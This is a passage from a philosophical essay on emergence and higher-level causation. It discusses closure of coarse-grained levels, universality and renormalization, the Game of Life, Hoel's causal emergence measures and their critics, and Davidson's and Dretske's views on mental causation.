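Here I is the information that the detailed past adds to the coarse past. If it is zero, Z is informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues also define a "causally closed" level, at which every distinction in the detailed past that matters to the future of Z also appears in the past of Z. This differs from the causal closure of the physical, which concerns physics as a whole. They prove that a level has one kind of closure if and only if it has the other.

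A level is *computationally* closed if one can get its ε-machine by merging states of the ε-machine for the detailed process. One then gets the same model whether one coarse-grains the data before finding the best model or finds the best model of the detailed data and coarse-grains that. When Z groups the states of X at each moment, informational closure guarantees computational closure.

The reverse is false, as a system with four states shows. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Group A contains states 1 and 2, and group B contains states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of A's and B's looks like the tosses of a fair coin. The best model of a fair coin has only one state, which can be formed by merging all the states of a more detailed model, so the level is computationally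 closed. But someone who knows the system's exact state can predict the next letter every time.

In the general theory, lumpability is a condition on histories. Any strongly lumpable grouping of the ε-machine's states gives an informationally closed level. A grouping that gives a memoryless process only for certain starting conditions can give a level like the coin tosses, but that level may not exist under other starting conditions.

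These results make part of the debate about autonomy exact. In the Ehrenfest gas, someone who wants to control how many molecules are in the left chamber gains nothing by knowing which ones they are. In this strong sense, the number makes a difference to its own future. The higher level therefore has its own dynamics, but it has no fundamental power of its own, because the law for the number follows from the rule for single molecules, which every molecule obeys.

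### Why fluids and magnets share a number

The Ehrenfest gas is only one kind of system, but physicists have also found laws that hold across systems with quite different parts, and they know why these laws hold.

Heat a sealed container of water and its vapour, and the two become more alike as the pressure rises. At about 374 °C the difference between them vanishes. A magnet also has a critical temperature, above which its atomic spins no longer line up and its magnetization m is zero. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the two densities ρ and the magnetization follow the same rule:

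$$\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{gas}}\;\propto\;(T_c-T)^{\beta},\qquad m\;\propto\;(T_c-T)^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx 0.33$$

When the temperature gets eight times closer to the critical temperature T_c, the magnetization of a magnet whose spins can point only up or down along one axis falls to about half, and so does the difference in density between a liquid and its vapor. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, methane and carbon monoxide, and found that after rescaling they lay close to a single curve with an exponent of one third.

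*What is emergence, after all?* gives part of the explanation by translating a model of a fluid into a model of a magnet. The fluid model divides the container into small cells, each either occupied or empty. Calling the occupied cells "up" and the empty ones "down" turns it into the magnet model. Real fluids and magnets are much more complicated than these models, and the translation doesn't explain why the complications don't change the exponent.

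The physicist Kenneth Wilson supplied the explanation in the early 1970s with the method of renormalization, which in a simple version goes as follows:

1. Divide the magnet into blocks three spins across.
2. Replace each block with a single spin, up or down according to the majority.
3. Work out how the new spins must affect one another for the large-scale behaviour to stay the same.
4. Shrink the picture to its original scale and repeat.

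Each round shrinks most of the numbers that describe the interactions. Near the critical point of a three-dimensional magnet, even the slowest of these to shrink falls to about 40% of its size per round, so about 1% of it is left after five rounds. The distance from the critical temperature, by contrast, grows almost sixfold per round. Systems that began with very different interactions therefore end up with nearly the same description, and the exponent depends only on that description.

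The exponent still depends on some facts about the parts. It is about 0.37 if the spins can point in any direction, and exactly 1/8 for up-or-down spins in a flat sheet. The details that don't affect the exponent do matter for other questions. The critical temperature of xenon is about 17 °C, far below that of water, and only the forces between the molecules explain the difference.

Systems with the same exponents belong to one universality class. Such a class meets Kim's challenge without appeal to selection. Water and a magnet are far less alike than jadeite and nephrite, yet measurements of β in one are good evidence about β in the other. They share a symmetry and a number of dimensions, neither of which is a kind of material.

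### Does physics explain why its own details don't matter?

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that at each new scale, understanding how large collections of particles behave requires new concepts and research as fundamental as any other.

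The philosopher Robert Batterman draws a stronger conclusion from universality. A complete account of xenon's molecules might explain why a sample of xenon has an exponent of 0.33. But adding similar accounts of methane and of a magnet would not explain why all three share that exponent, because the accounts would not show which details were unnecessary. Batterman adds that the renormalization argument treats the system as infinitely large, since a finite system has no perfectly sharp transition. He concludes that the explanation is not a reduction to the real, finite parts. Robertson and Wilson report that he has also argued that explaining everything from the top down or everything from the bottom up is a false choice.

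Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes two reductionist claims. The first is that physics can explain every individual occurrence that the other sciences explain, and the second is that physics can explain every law of those sciences. Batterman's argument is about the second.

Alexander Franklin defends a reductive explanation of the laws. The renormalization argument starts from a description of how the parts interact and shows that most details of the interactions make no difference. The features that do matter, such as the symmetry of the spins, are also part of the microscopic description. On this account, the lower level also explains why the higher level is autonomous. The argument treats the system as infinite, but a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and reductionists can reply that the difference between its behaviour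 and that of an infinite system is too small to measure.

I think Franklin is right about this case. Batterman is right that adding more facts about xenon would not explain universality, but that only shows that a reductive explanation has to select the right facts. Anyone who thinks that higher-level states are causes also has reason to welcome Franklin's position, because a law that physics explains is still a law. Such a law differs from Broad's trans-ordinal laws, which were supposed to have no explanation. But Franklin's position rules out using universality as evidence that fluids and magnets have powers their parts and interactions don't account for.

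Extending the result to thirst would need further argument. Nobody has a renormalization argument for brains or markets, and their laws probably come more from selection and design than from anything like a critical point.

### Gliders

Other writers look for emergence where there is no shortcut to working out what a system will do. Mark Bedau calls a state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating every step. This narrower sense of weak emergence is about how a state can be derived, not what it can do.

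His examples include the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running a simulation, that a glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally after 400 steps if nothing gets in its way.

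Another pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, spreads and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into 116 live cells, including six gliders that move away from the rest. The only known way to find this out is to run the rules. So the R-pentomino's final state seems to be emergent in Bedau's sense, whereas the position of a lone glider is not.

The glider is the better candidate for a higher-level cause because it lasts, moves at a fixed speed, and has regular effects on the things it hits. The law about gliders is useful because it lets us ignore the individual cells. When an outcome can be predicted only by simulating every cell, there is no such law for that outcome. The laws of the higher sciences therefore tend not to cover incompressible behaviour of this kind.

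Neither pattern has a new power. If a glider could do something that the rule for cells did not provide for, somewhere a dead cell would come alive with two live neighbours, or with four. This never happens in the Game of Life, however long or surprising the pattern's history. The need to simulate is a fact about how much work prediction takes. In physics, a new power would make something like an ion leave its predicted path, and the length of a simulation gives no reason to expect that.

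### Questions that no computer can settle

Some behaviour is even harder to derive. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life can be combined into a general-purpose computer, so no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever die out.

Mile Gu and colleagues (2009) studied infinite, repeating lattices of up-or-down spins and showed how to choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement encodes the steps of a computation. The magnetization of the lattice then depends on what the computation does in the long run, and no general method can calculate it from the interactions.

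Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf (2015) proved a similar result for the spectral gap, the difference between a quantum material's two lowest energy levels. The gap affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. They constructed interactions on an infinite two-dimensional lattice where whether there is a gap depends on whether a certain program halts, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a gap exists.

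Both results are about infinite lattices and whole families of cases. For a finite lattice of up-or-down spins, a computer could in principle go through all the arrangements, although 300 spins have about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each infinite lattice either has a gap or doesn't, even if no general method can determine which.

These properties cannot be derived even with unlimited time, but that does not give them new causal powers. A computer whose program never halts obeys the same circuit laws at every step as one whose program halts after a second. Turing's theorem limits what anyone can work out in advance about such machines, but it does not change how they operate. Chalmers defines strong emergence by what can be deduced in principle, so the magnetization of Gu's lattices may count as strongly emergent. Yet the energy of each spin depends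 only on its neighbours and any magnetic field around it, as the microscopic rule requires.

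## Measuring causal power at different scales

In the Ehrenfest gas, the number of molecules in one chamber obeys its own law, but that law doesn't determine how much causal power the number has, or whether it has more than the detailed arrangements behind it. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed calculating this by measuring how strongly a system's present state influences its next state, both for detailed states and for groups of them. In some systems the groups scored higher, which they called causal emergence. By this standard, the woman's thirst could have more causal power than N1, even though N1 guarantees that she is thirsty.

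### Three lamps

Suppose a circuit links three lamps. If all three are on, they stay on. Otherwise, all three are off at the next step. The lamps have eight possible states. Let state 1 be all off, state 8 all on, and states 2 to 7 the six mixtures. Then states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself.

An experimenter puts the lamps into each of the eight states equally often and records what comes next. The score, called effective information, is the average amount that the starting state reveals about the next one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, treats it as the information that interventions carry about their effects. With C for the starting state and E for the next one,

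$$EI = H(E)-H(E\mid C),\qquad H(E)=\sum_e p(e)\log_2\frac{1}{p(e)}$$

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows the starting state, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Anyone who knows the lamps' starting state can predict the next one for certain, so H(E|C) is zero. Without that knowledge, state 1 has a probability of 7/8 and state 8 has a probability of 1/8:

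$$EI_{\text{micro}}=\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87+\tfrac18\log_2 8\approx 0.54\text{ bits}$$

States 1 to 7 can form one group, A, with state 8 alone in a second group, B. Each group always leads to itself, so an experimenter who sets A and B equally often gets 1 bit, 0.46 bits more than with the detailed description.

Hoel explains such gains by splitting effective information into three quantities. For a system with n states,

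$$EI=\log_2 n\,\times(\text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy})$$

$$\text{determinism}=1-\frac{H(E\mid C)}{\log_2 n},\qquad \text{degeneracy}=1-\frac{H(E)}{\log_2 n}$$

Determinism is low when a state can lead to many different states. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same one. The lamps lose information through degeneracy. In Hoel's own eight-state example, states 1 to 7 lead to one another at random, so the loss comes from noise, but the total is the same:

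| System | log₂ n | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, eight states | 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Hoel's noisy system, eight states | 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Either system, two groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping always lowers log₂ n, so it raises the score only if it removes enough noise or degeneracy to compensate. Grouping raised the score of a network of six logic gates from 2.43 bits to 3.

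Hoel compares higher-level states to error-correcting codes. If a sender used all eight lamp states as different signals, the receiver could not tell seven of them apart. Treating those seven as one signal removes the confusion. The comparison also suggests a limit to grouping, because a code helps a sender use a channel well but doesn't improve the channel itself.

### How often to try each state

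The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, uses the same eight-state system and attributes the whole gain to a "normalization issue". If an experimenter sets each detailed state equally often, group A comes up seven times in eight, because it has seven members. But the group calculation gives A a weight of only 1/2. With weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the groups also give 0.54 bits.

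One can also remove the mismatch in the other direction. Suppose the experimenter sets state 8 half the time and each of the other seven states one time in fourteen. The detailed description then gives 1 bit, just as the groups do:

| How often the experimenter sets A and B | Detailed states | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 7/8, B 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hoel's comparison: each detailed state equally often, then each group equally often | 0.54 | 1 |

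When exact states and groups of states are used to describe the same experiment, the exact state always provides at least as much information about what comes next, because anyone who knows it can work out the group.

Hoel, in *A primer on causal emergence*, replies that each scale needs its own experiments. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter tries "up" and "down" equally often, without first counting the arrangements of atoms that amount to "up". Medical researchers likewise assign patients to treatments without weighting each treatment by the number of microscopic ways to carry it out. If experimenters had to use such weights, the strength of the link between switch and bulb would depend on facts about atoms that make no difference to whether the bulb lights. Hoel adds that applying the groups' weights to the detailed states treats the microscale as if it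 were a macroscale.

Hoel is right about how to test a switch, but this doesn't justify the comparison between scales. For the groups, he recommends an experiment that sets A and B equally often. Someone who ran it while recording the exact state of every lamp would also get 1 bit. The additional 0.46 bits therefore come from running a different experiment, not from the higher-level description. Effective information can still help an experimenter choose which interventions to make. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved it is the only correct measure of causal strength.

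### What an average can conceal

The lamps are an unusually simple case because every state in group A has the same effect. Suppose a fault in the circuit makes state 7 lead to state 8 half the time and to state 1 otherwise. An experimenter who sets A by using state 3 will never see all the lamps on at the next step, but one who uses state 7 will see them all on half the time. The effect of setting A is then ambiguous, like the effect of raising total cholesterol.

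Hoel's method defines setting the system to A as the average of setting it to each of A's members, so by its calculation A leads to B one time in fourteen. The groups still score higher than the detailed states, at 0.81 bits against 0.57. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that this kind of averaging produces a definite number even though the intervention has no definite effect, and that another way of averaging would produce a different number.

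They also argue that the order of two operations should not matter. One operation is to group the states, and the other is to skip over intermediate times, for instance by asking only what happens after two steps. With the faulty lamps, the order does matter:

- Follow the detailed states for two steps and then group them, and A leads to B about 7% of the time.
- Group the states first and then follow the groups for two steps, and the figure is about 14%.

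The 7% is correct. Any lamps still in A after one step are in state 1, where they will stay. The model of the groups loses that information, so at the next step it again spreads the probability evenly over states 1 to 7. Lumpable groupings, such as A and B in the original circuit, don't have this problem. *Causal Emergence* attributes both difficulties to the averaging and to equal weights that come from outside the system.

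### Better explanations or new powers?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that even if the calculation is correct, a higher effective information score identifies a better causal explanation but not additional causal powers. Grouping the lamps' states doesn't change how the lamps behave, and every intervention on a group is also an intervention on some detailed state.

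He doesn't take this to mean that the groups are merely convenient. He draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which James Ladyman and Don Ross made more precise. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and describes something more efficiently than a complete list of details. Whether one description is more efficient than another is an objective matter. "All on or not" is a real pattern in the lamps' behaviour, while "lamp 2 on or not" is a poor guide to what they will do.

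Dewhurst is right that the score gives no evidence of new powers. Hoel accepts supervenience and doesn't claim that physics is incomplete, so his theory concerns weak emergence at most. But weak emergence doesn't require new powers, and on Woodward's account of causation the groups are causes as well as parts of a good explanation.

### Sufficiency and necessity

As Hoel, in *Now published*, acknowledges, the use of effective information left some readers unconvinced by the original theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces it with two simpler quantities:

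$$\text{suff}(c,e)=P(e\mid c),\qquad \text{nec}(c,e)=1-P(e\mid \text{not } c)$$

Sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows the cause. Necessity is high when the effect would probably not have followed a different cause. A scale's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1.

In the original lamp circuit, every state is sufficient for what follows it. But state 3 is hardly necessary for state 1, because six of the seven other states would also have led there. Each state in A therefore has a necessity of 1/7. State 8 has a necessity of 1, since no other state leads to it. The detailed description scores 0.25, the average over all eight states. The grouped description scores 1, because A is both sufficient and necessary for A, and B for B.

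Hoel also divides effective information by log₂ n, which gives a score equal to determinism minus degeneracy. This score is 0.18 for the detailed states and 1 for the groups.

Both versions show a gain, so the next question is whether it still depends on setting A and B equally often. The table gives the score of the detailed states followed by that of the groups:

| Weights | Effective information | Determinism minus degeneracy | Sufficiency plus necessity, minus 1 |
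|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at each scale | 0.54 → 1 | 0.18 → 1 | 0.25 → 1 |
| Equal for the eight states, so 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 1 |
| Half for state 1, half for state 8, none for the rest | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

In the second row, the version based on determinism still shows a gain, but only because it divides the same 0.54 bits by 3 for the detailed states and by 1 for the groups. This gives people who accept Aaronson's argument no reason to change their minds.

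The version based on sufficiency and necessity avoids Aaronson's objection, because the groups score 1 however often the experimenter sets each of them. The gain now comes from the alternatives with which each state is compared. State 3's alternatives include six states that have the same effect, whereas A's only alternative is B.

Necessity is a graded form of List and Menzies's second condition. Suppose the woman reaches in N1, N2 and N3 but not in N0, and all four states count equally. The neural states then score 0.5 on Hoel's measure and thirst scores 1. This result agrees with List and Menzies, who also favoured thirst, but the disjunctive property of being in N1 or N2 or N3 scores 1 as well.

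The third row shows that the weights of the detailed states still matter. After one step the lamps are always in state 1 or state 8, never in one of the mixtures. If only those two states count as alternatives, state 1 is fully necessary for what follows and the gain disappears. Hoel would object that causation concerns what would happen under interventions, not what a system usually does. This is a good reason to consider the mixtures, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give them.

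Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tried to show that causal emergence doesn't depend on any one measure. They tested a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields on a system whose detailed states alternate between two groups. All the measures showed a gain in at least some cases. The later version, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), reports that this held under three ways of weighting the alternatives, except that effective information showed no gain on average when the weights came from the system's own long-run behaviour, as Aaronson's argument implies.

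Nearly all of these measures combine sufficiency with necessity, so their agreement is unsurprising. It shows that the result is robust across one family of measures, but not that those measures capture causal power.

*Consilience in Causation* also explains why equal weights can give absurd results. Suppose you ask a friend to water a plant, the friend forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it, so if every possibility counts equally, the Queen is as much to blame as the friend. The suggested remedy is to consider only alternatives close to what happened, though how close they must be remains unsettled. A formula for necessity doesn't solve this problem, which Kertész also raised about the realizers of thirst.

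### Dividing the credit among scales

In his original theory, Hoel looked for a single best scale. The new theory merges the detailed states step by step into a coarse grouping and credits each scale along the way with whatever it adds to the previous scale's score.

For the lamps, such a path merges the members of A until only two groups remain. With m groups, including state 8 by itself, the score is 2/m:

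| Groups | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Gain | – | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Hoel then measures how evenly the gains are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, the emergent complexity is

$$EC=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The measure is zero when a single step supplies the whole gain, and highest when all steps contribute equally. In Hoel's comparison of two other eight-state systems, the one with structure at an intermediate scale scores 2.07 bits and the one without it scores 1.67.

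The lamps score about 2.2 bits, or 2.0 with the version based on determinism. Both scores are higher than that of Hoel's system without intermediate structure, yet the lamps have no interesting intermediate scale. Their gains are spread out because every merger removes one more state that duplicates the others. Merging states 2 and 5, for example, produces a gain, although "the lamps were in state 2 or 5" is not a useful explanation of anything.

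*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) removes the need to choose a path by considering every possible grouping of states. An eight-state system has 4,140 groupings, counting the one that leaves every state separate. A grouping contributes only if it scores higher than every finer grouping that could be merged to form it. In a five-state system with a source, a two-state cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 groupings contribute. The largest contribution comes from the grouping into source, cycle and end states, which is the one a person would probably choose.

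They also designed systems in which only one grouping contributes. These systems are built from cycles of states, in which the system advances with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. A cycle's behaviour becomes simpler only when all its states are merged. Combining such cycles let them choose how many groups the contributing scale had. In systems with 877 possible groupings, no other scale contributed. They also studied networks of 40 states, in which the way causal contributions were spread across scales depended on how much more likely new connections were to go to states that already had many.

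These examples show that the method can pick out meaningful structure, but in the lamp example it also favors arbitrary groupings. Each of the 876 groupings that leave state 8 by itself scores higher than all the finer ones beneath it, and so makes a positive contribution. These include arbitrary groupings such as {1, 4}, {2}, {3, 5, 6}, {7}, {8}. A positive contribution is therefore not enough to show that a grouping is a natural level of description.

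*Engineering Emergence* also drops a consistency check used in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, where Hoel discards any grouping that mispredicts the detailed system over the next five steps. This check excludes the faulty-lamp grouping that Eberhardt and Lee's argument calls into question. Jansma and Hoel omit it because they found that it made no significant difference to their results. It may be unnecessary for their systems, but anyone who applies the method to other systems would have to test again whether it matters.

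### The whole against its parts

In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different comparison. They ask whether a feature of the whole system predicts its own future better than the parts do separately. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the basic test in this form, where V is the feature, the X's are the parts and I is the information that one variable carries about another:

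$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_i I(X_t^i;V_{t+1})$$

A positive Ψ is enough for causal emergence in their sense. It indicates synergy, information that the parts carry together but not separately. The opposite is redundancy, information that each of several parts carries by itself.

Let V be whether all three lamps are on, and let all eight states be equally likely. V then carries 0.54 bits of information about its own next value, while each lamp alone carries about 0.14 bits about V's next value. Subtracting the three lamps' total from 0.54 leaves about 0.13 bits, so V is emergent.

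Their test for downward causation similarly measures how much better V predicts the future of a single lamp than the lamps do separately, and the result is again 0.13 bits. But each lamp is just following the rule that depends on all three. This is not downward causation in the sense that worried Kim, because no feature of the whole interferes with what the parts would otherwise do. Neither test compares V with the complete state of the lamps, which predicts the future at least as well as V does.

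The basic test can also give misleading results. Suppose the lamps have settled and are either all on or all off, with equal probability. Each lamp alone now predicts V perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits, because the subtraction counts the same bit three times. In systems with many similar parts, this overcounting can hide real synergy.

Sas and colleagues correct the error by adding back the redundant information in stages, starting with the information that all the parts share. This raises the value for the settled lamps from −2 to zero, which is right because any one lamp provides all the information. They report that the corrected measures detected emergence in simulated flocks and in data from real ones.

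The correction requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers don't agree on one. In their case studies, Sas and colleagues define the redundancy of several parts as the smallest amount of information that any of them carries alone. When all eight lamp states are equally likely, this definition raises Ψ from 0.13 to 0.41 bits. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, combine the approach with Hoel's interventions. Setting every combination equally often makes the lamps independent of one another. On their account, this reduces the redundancy to zero, so their measure of synergy is 0.13 bits. Both methods find some synergy in the three lamps, but their results differ by a factor of about three, even though they were published in the same year.

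Hoel's main criticism of this approach is that it usually depends on how a system happens to behave. If a ring of components keeps copying the same value, each component controls the next, but observation alone reveals no information passing between them because the value never changes. Sas and colleagues also note that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. The advantage is that researchers can apply these measures to recordings of systems they cannot set to arbitrary states.

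### Proteins and a reaching monkey

In 2021 Brennan Klein, Hoel and colleagues applied effective information to the protein networks of more than 1,800 species, which contained about 8.8 million interactions. They treated each protein as a state and its interactions as the possible next steps of an imaginary walker moving at random through the network. They then looked for groups of proteins that would make the walker's movements less uncertain. These groups were more pronounced in eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, than in bacteria and archaea. Proteins in the groups also belonged to more resilient parts of the networks.

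The authors suggested that evolution may favour this arrangement because a cell can benefit from having many interchangeable parts at a small scale and reliable behaviour at a larger one. The data fit this idea but don't test it directly. A link between two proteins shows that they interact, but a random walk over such links doesn't show how changing one protein affects another. The study measured the structure of networks across the tree of life, and further experiments would be needed to show that the groups act as causes.

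Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on an example closer to the woman's reaching, using recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain while it reached for food. They combined the recordings into a signal that predicted the position of the animal's wrist, and Ψ for that signal was positive. So the signal carried information about its own future that the electrodes, taken one at a time, did not account for.

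This is evidence that many regions of the cortex jointly encode a reach. But the signal combines voltages from electrodes that each average over a very large number of neurons. Like the average firing rate in Andersen's monkeys, the signal is a neural property.

### Does a higher score answer Kim?

Physics poses a difficulty for Hoel's theory. If every state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one, each is fully sufficient and necessary for its successor. The detailed description then has the highest possible score, so no grouping can improve on it. The complete states of an isolated system behave this way in classical mechanics, and in quantum mechanics between measurements. The lamps' later state can fail to show which mixture they started from only because traces of it remain elsewhere, such as in the heat of the wires.

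Hoel accepts that causal emergence would vanish in such a case. He replies that a closed model with no uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, and nobody could then intervene on it from outside. The systems scientists study are open, and their descriptions contain noise and convergence. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a tool for biology or neuroscience, but a weak basis for saying that higher levels have more causal power than physics, because the gain depends on leaving out part of the physics.

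Even for open systems, the score is consistent with every step of Kim's argument. Hoel's measure scores thirst higher because thirst is more *necessary*, but N1 remains just as sufficient, and Kim's argument depends on sufficiency. The original theory seemed to reverse the exclusion argument, with the higher level excluding the lower one. Hoel now regards that result as counterintuitive and prefers to let each scale add its own contribution.

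Dividing the credit in this way also concedes something to Kim, because it treats causation as a fixed quantity to be divided among scales, much like his metaphor of work, which Block rejected. And if Kim is right that causes must produce their effects, a measure of what would have happened under other conditions cannot show how much the thirst contributed to producing its effect.

Experimenters can use the measures to find which variable gives the most reliable and specific control over an outcome. That variable differs from system to system, as it did for the woman's own arm and the robotic one. Someone who thinks that a cause is whatever gives such control can use the scores to compare causes, but anyone else will need another argument before accepting that a higher score means more causal power.

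## Mental causation: beliefs, decisions and conscious experience

So far the woman's thirst has stood for any higher-level state, but it has features that temperature and rigidity lack. It gives her a reason to reach for the glass, it is a desire for something outside her head, and it feels a certain way. Each feature has led some philosophers to doubt that minds move bodies, and answering one doubt may not answer the others.

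The best-known experiments on the subject concern when decisions form, and they do not settle the exclusion problem. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked, and to note the position of a dot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about half a second before the movement, but people dated the urge to only about a fifth of a second before it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner took such results to show that unconscious processes cause our actions and that conscious will is an illusion. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed instead that brain activity fluctuates at random and a movement starts when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings backwards from the movement would then show a gradual build-up, even if nobody had decided anything when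 it began. The exclusion problem arises whenever decisions form, because an early decision would still have a neural realizer, and a late one could still be a link between the earlier activity and the movement. Some dualists cite Libet's work to support their own models, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

### Causes without psychological laws

Donald Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

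1. Some mental events cause physical events.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. There are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

A strict law has no exceptions, though it may be probabilistic. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why only physics seems to have such laws. Someone who intends to raise a hand may fail to because a piece of plaster falls on their head, and psychological laws don't cover falling plaster. Nothing outside physics can interfere with the basic constituents of the world in this way, because the only things that could affect them are other basic constituents.

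Davidson also had a reason, specific to minds, for thinking that no strict law could tie a belief to a neural state. We work out people's beliefs and desires together by assuming that they are mostly reasonable, and physics has no standard of reasonableness. If the woman ignores the glass, for example, we may decide that she thinks the water is dirty, not that she has stopped being thirsty.

Davidson's solution is that the principles are all true and that mental events are physical events. Suppose her thirst caused her to reach. A strict law must cover the two events, and since it can't be a psychological law, it must be a physical one. Physical laws apply to events only under physical descriptions, so her thirst must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous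 because no strict laws govern events described as mental. Unusually, he argued that mental events are physical without any evidence about which neural states go with which thoughts.

Critics replied that Davidson had shown how the event could be a cause, but not how its being a thirst could matter. If the strict law involves only physical properties, the event seems to have moved her arm because of those properties, and its being a thirst seems as irrelevant as the paperweight's colour. Davidson answered in 1993 that causation relates events however anyone describes them, so it makes no sense to ask whether an event caused something "as" mental. But we can sensibly ask whether the paperweight had its effect because of its colour, and the answer is no.

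A better reply is that the objection proves too much. If only the properties in strict laws mattered, the fact that the object that hit the Earth was a meteorite would be irrelevant to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Fodor argued in 1989 that a property can matter causally by figuring in laws that hold only other things being equal, as the laws of geology and psychology do. That seems right, and it removes the special difficulty about lawlessness. But N1 also figures in laws that cover the reaching, so the exclusion problem remains.

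### Wanting water

A harder problem comes from what the desire is about. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Suppose the woman has a double there who matches her cell for cell, ignoring the water in human cells. The double has never encountered or heard of H₂O. Putnam argued that the double's word "water" refers to XYZ, and Tyler Burge and others extended the point to thoughts. One woman wants water and the other wants XYZ, although nothing inside their heads differs in a way that affects their nerves, and both reach for the glass.

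Muscles respond to nerve signals, and those signals are the same in both women, so the object of the desire seems to play no part in causing the movement. Fred Dretske compared this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if the word had meant something else or nothing.

Bennett's test for overdetermination doesn't help here. It ruled out overdetermination in the case of thirst because N1 without thirst was impossible. But the double has N1 without a desire for *water*, and she still reaches. One could enlarge the basis of the desire to include the woman's surroundings and history, but then most of that basis plays no part in moving her arm.

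Some philosophers, including Fodor in the 1980s, replied that the twins share a "narrow" content, roughly a desire for the drinkable stuff that comes out of taps around here, and that this narrow content causes their behavior. Dretske kept the ordinary content but changed what it explains. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating. The electrician who connected the thermostat to the boiler is a structuring cause, since with different wiring the same drop might have rung the doorbell.

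In the woman's case, learning connected the brain state to the movement. When she was small, a state of her brain responded to water, so the movements it happened to produce often ended in a drink, and her brain strengthened the connections that led to them. The fact that the state indicated water therefore helps explain why it moves her arm now. But content helps explain only how the connection formed, and today's movement needs just the connection, however it came about. An exact copy of the woman that formed by accident a minute ago would also reach for the glass, even though on Dretske's account none of its states would yet be about anything.

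Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave up the claim that content itself produces behaviour. In one of their examples, boiling water cracks a closed glass container. Only the few molecules that strike the glass hard enough to break a bond produce the crack. Yet the temperature also explains it, because at that temperature some molecule or other was almost certain to strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things will happen while electrical states produce them. In the same way, the woman's desire for water ensures that she is in some internal state or other that will move her hand towards water. On their view, the desire is causally relevant but not causally efficacious.

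Anyone who thinks that causes must produce their effects will see this as a concession to Kim, though on reasonable terms, but those who think that causation is dependence had no need to concede. The woman's action depends on her wanting water. Without that desire, she would most likely have been in the same room on the same planet but not thirsty, and she would have left the glass alone. Twin Earth is too remote to be the nearest alternative. Weslake's calculator example is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because by some tests of dependence the meaning of a calculator's states also causes what it displays.

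### If feelings did nothing

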